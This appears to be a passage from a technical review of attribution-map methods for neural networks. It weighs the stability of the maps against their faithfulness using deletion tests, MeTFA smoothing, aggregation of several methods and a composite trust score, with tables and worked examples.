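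Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing the balance between faithfulness and stability explicitly, by computing maps that minimise a weighted sum of the errors in each. Suppose a feature has a gradient of 0 at one input and 2 at a similar input. If the squared difference between the two maps counts half as much as their squared errors, the scores that minimise the sum are 0.5 and 1.5. With a very large weight on stability, both scores approach 1. The right weight depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite a study in which people audited a model better with faithful explanations but reasoned better about hypothetical cases with stable ones.

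In a different test, the plain gradient did best, and its advantage was even clearer. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image in small steps, rather than removing pixels, and measures how fast the network's accuracy falls. The gradient has a built-in advantage in this test because it gives the direction in which a small change affects the output most. Networks trained to resist noise did not generally have more faithful maps, although their maps looked more convincing.

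Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on the size of the change to the input. If the change is tiny, it is hard to predict the effect better than the gradient does, and smoothing tends to look harmful. If the change removes whole features, as in a deletion test, a smoothed map may predict the effect better. However, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note that common image networks sometimes rely on detail as fine as individual pixels, and they argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining a simplified substitute for the model.

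Changing the network instead of the map may make maps more stable with less harm to deletion scores. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* added a smoothing filter to the networks' internal feature maps during adversarial training. The attribution maps became more stable under noise, and the deletion scores were about as good as with adversarial training alone. This training method does not help with a model already in use.

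### Robust deletion scores

In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) replaced the plain average with MeTFA, a method less sensitive to outliers. It computes maps for ten noisy copies of an image, sorts each pixel's ten scores, and averages the second-lowest through the eighth-lowest. For RISE on one network, this cut the typical variation of a pixel's score under noise from 0.116 to 0.050.

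They then measured faithfulness on 1,000 images using the ordinary deletion area and robust deletion, which keeps the original image's map but runs the deletion test on noisy versions of that image. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Deletion, original map | Deletion, MeTFA | Robust deletion, original map | Robust deletion, MeTFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.404 | 0.428 |
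| RISE | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.485 | 0.450 |
| IGOS | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

Score-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, and IGOS searches for a small region that determines the prediction. MeTFA made ordinary deletion scores slightly worse for RISE, Score-CAM and IGOS, and improved robust deletion scores only for RISE.

Gan and colleagues nevertheless report a large gain in robust faithfulness, because they define it as the robust insertion score minus the robust deletion score, and robust insertion rose for every method. For RISE, it rose from 0.86 to 1.30. They divide each insertion area by the model's score for the complete noisy image, so a value above 1 means that partly restored images scored higher, on average, than the complete one. If noise lowers a complete image's score to 0.01 and partly restored versions average 0.5, that image contributes a value of 50. A few such images could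 account for much of the gain, but the published averages do not show whether they do.

The robust scores measure whether one map remains useful for similar images, which the clinician needs when applying the same explanation to a second recording. They do not measure map stability, because the map never changes during the test.

On short texts, MeTFA also improved the ordinary deletion results. The attribution method used on those texts, LEMNA, relies on random samples, so averaging may have removed errors rather than real detail. But RISE also relies on random samples, and its ordinary deletion result got worse.

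### Combining different methods

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) take a weighted average of several methods' maps for the same image, rather than averaging one method's maps over noisy copies. They choose the weights separately for each image to minimise average sensitivity, infidelity or the sum of the two.

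Averaging maps helps because their errors can cancel. Suppose removing a patch lowers the output by 1.0, and two maps predict falls of 1.4 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The average of the two maps predicts a fall of 1.1, with a squared error of 0.01. If both maps had predicted 1.4, averaging would not have reduced the error.

The next table gives mean results for 500 ImageNet images and one network. The stability measure is relative input stability, where lower is better. The deletion test is ROAD, which fills removed pixels with values estimated from their surroundings. The ROAD figures are the change in the model's score after removing the top 10% of pixels, where more negative is better.

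| Method | Stability | Infidelity | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.61 | 3.21 | −3.09 |
| VarGrad | 7.22 | 3.18 | −2.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.69 | 3.14 | −0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.10 | 3.59 | −1.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.18 | 3.61 | −1.57 |
| Gradient | 9.13 | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 9.47 | 3.84 | −0.63 |
| Combination, equal weights | 5.33 | 3.16 | −2.21 |
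| Combination, lowest infidelity | 5.73 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
| Combination, best stability | 3.27 | 2.97 | −3.36 |

These results are the best evidence that stable methods do better in deletion tests. Across the seven single methods, the rank correlation between stability and the deletion result is 0.82. The correlation between infidelity and the deletion result is only 0.29, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness. The combination with weights chosen for stability also beat the one with weights chosen for infidelity in the deletion test, and still did when 20% or 30% of the pixels were removed.

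The rows for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients may be swapped, since SmoothGrad did better in the paper's other tables. Swapping them would not change the correlations. Seven related methods provide about as weak evidence as the six that Wei and colleagues compared, and the result comes from one network.

Choosing weights for stability alone also works only if every map in the pool is informative. A map that never changes would have a sensitivity of zero, so it would receive all the weight.

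### Stable maps that disrupt the image

A stable map can do well in a deletion test without being informative. Anani and colleagues, who certified which pixels keep their label under every small change, also ran a deletion test on 100 images. They removed the pixels certified as important, most important first, and recorded the network's confidence.

Anani and colleagues ran deletion tests with last-layer maps from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation. These maps were nearly constant grid patterns that were very stable but no better than chance at picking out the right photograph. Confidence still fell steeply in the deletion tests. Anani and colleagues suspect that cutting a regular grid out of an image disrupts the network whatever the image shows. In a comparison across methods, such maps would make stability and deletion results look related even though the maps contain no information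 about the prediction.

For maps computed at the input pixels, LRP and RISE caused the steepest falls in confidence. They also did best on certification and localised the right photograph well, so Anani and colleagues conclude that these two methods offer the best balance of the three properties. But the deletion result depends on the certification result, because the test removes only certified pixels. If a method has very few certified pixels, the test removes very few, even if the method's ordinary map is faithful. Running the test on the same number of pixels for every method would separate the two results.

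### What a combined trust score hides

Some researchers add stability and faithfulness into a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on three classifiers that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. For each of 30 test cases, they computed

robustness = 1 − mean divergence between the original map and the maps of ten noisy copies

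fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / f(x), averaged over five values of k

trust score = ½ × robustness + ½ × fidelity

They interpret high fidelity as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. But their formula gives a fidelity of 1 when the prediction does not change at all, so high fidelity means the opposite. Their figures match the formula, since fidelity mostly falls as they remove more features.

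The map based on the admission number never changes, and removing its top feature has no effect, so its trust score is a perfect 1. The correct map for the patient with a heart rate of 70 is just as stable, but removing its top feature lowers the disease score by 89%, so its fidelity is 0.11 and its trust score is 0.56.

One can repair the score by using the relative change in the prediction itself instead of 1 minus that change.

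| Classifier and method | Robustness | Relative change | Trust score, published | Trust score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.20 | 0.850 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.12 | 0.812 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.38 | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.19 | 0.756 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.24 | 0.729 | 0.47 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.38 | 0.640 | 0.52 |

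The neural network with LIME falls from second place to last. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, rises to first place with SHAP, but this is not good evidence that its maps are better. SHAP gave every feature a score of zero in some cases. To avoid dividing by zero, Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each score, which turns an empty map into a perfectly even one. If the noisy copies also have empty maps, the case counts as completely stable. XGBoost's relative change was also about 0.38 for both methods, whether they removed 3 features or 82, so it reflects the classifier more than the maps.

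Even a correctly built sum gives the same score to a map with a robustness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0 as to a map with a robustness of 0 and a faithfulness of 1. Reporting the two averages separately avoids this problem but doesn't show how many inputs do well on both measures. If 80% of inputs have a stable map and 80% have a good deletion result, the share with both could be anything from 60% to 80%. Finding the actual share requires counting the inputs that pass both tests.

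### Across methods and within a method

Yeh and colleagues, Decker and colleagues, and Anani and colleagues compare the average scores of different methods. Gan and colleagues compare averages before and after smoothing. Ralinirina and colleagues compute stability and deletion scores for every input but publish only the means. None of these studies reports in its main results how the two scores correlate across inputs for a single method.

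The correlation between stability and deletion score within a method can have the opposite sign to the correlation across methods. Suppose three methods explain the same three inputs. Each cell gives the similarity between the original map and the maps of noisy copies of the input, followed by the score drop in the deletion test.

| | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.80 |
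| Input 2 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.70 |
| Input 3 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.70 |

Methods with more stable maps have larger mean score drops, with a correlation of 1 across the three pairs of means. Within each method, the correlation is −1. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of 0.6, which describes neither relationship. A researcher would be right to choose method R for the whole dataset, but a clinician who then trusted only R's most stable maps would keep the ones with the smallest score drops.

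Real data could easily show this pattern. If a prediction is far from the decision boundary, noise may change the map little, and corrupting the right features may hardly lower the model's output score. Both effects would come from the prediction, so a negative correlation between stability and deletion results within a method would not mean that its stable maps are worse.

To allow for this, researchers could compare each map's score drop with the drops from random orders on the same input, or rescale it to the attainable range, and then compute the correlation separately for each method. Researchers who kept both scores for every image already have much of the data. If the corrected correlation were clearly positive, the clinician could count a map's stability as some evidence that it is faithful. If it were near zero, a map's stability across 50 noisy copies would not help the clinician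 judge whether the highlighted heartbeats mattered to the model.
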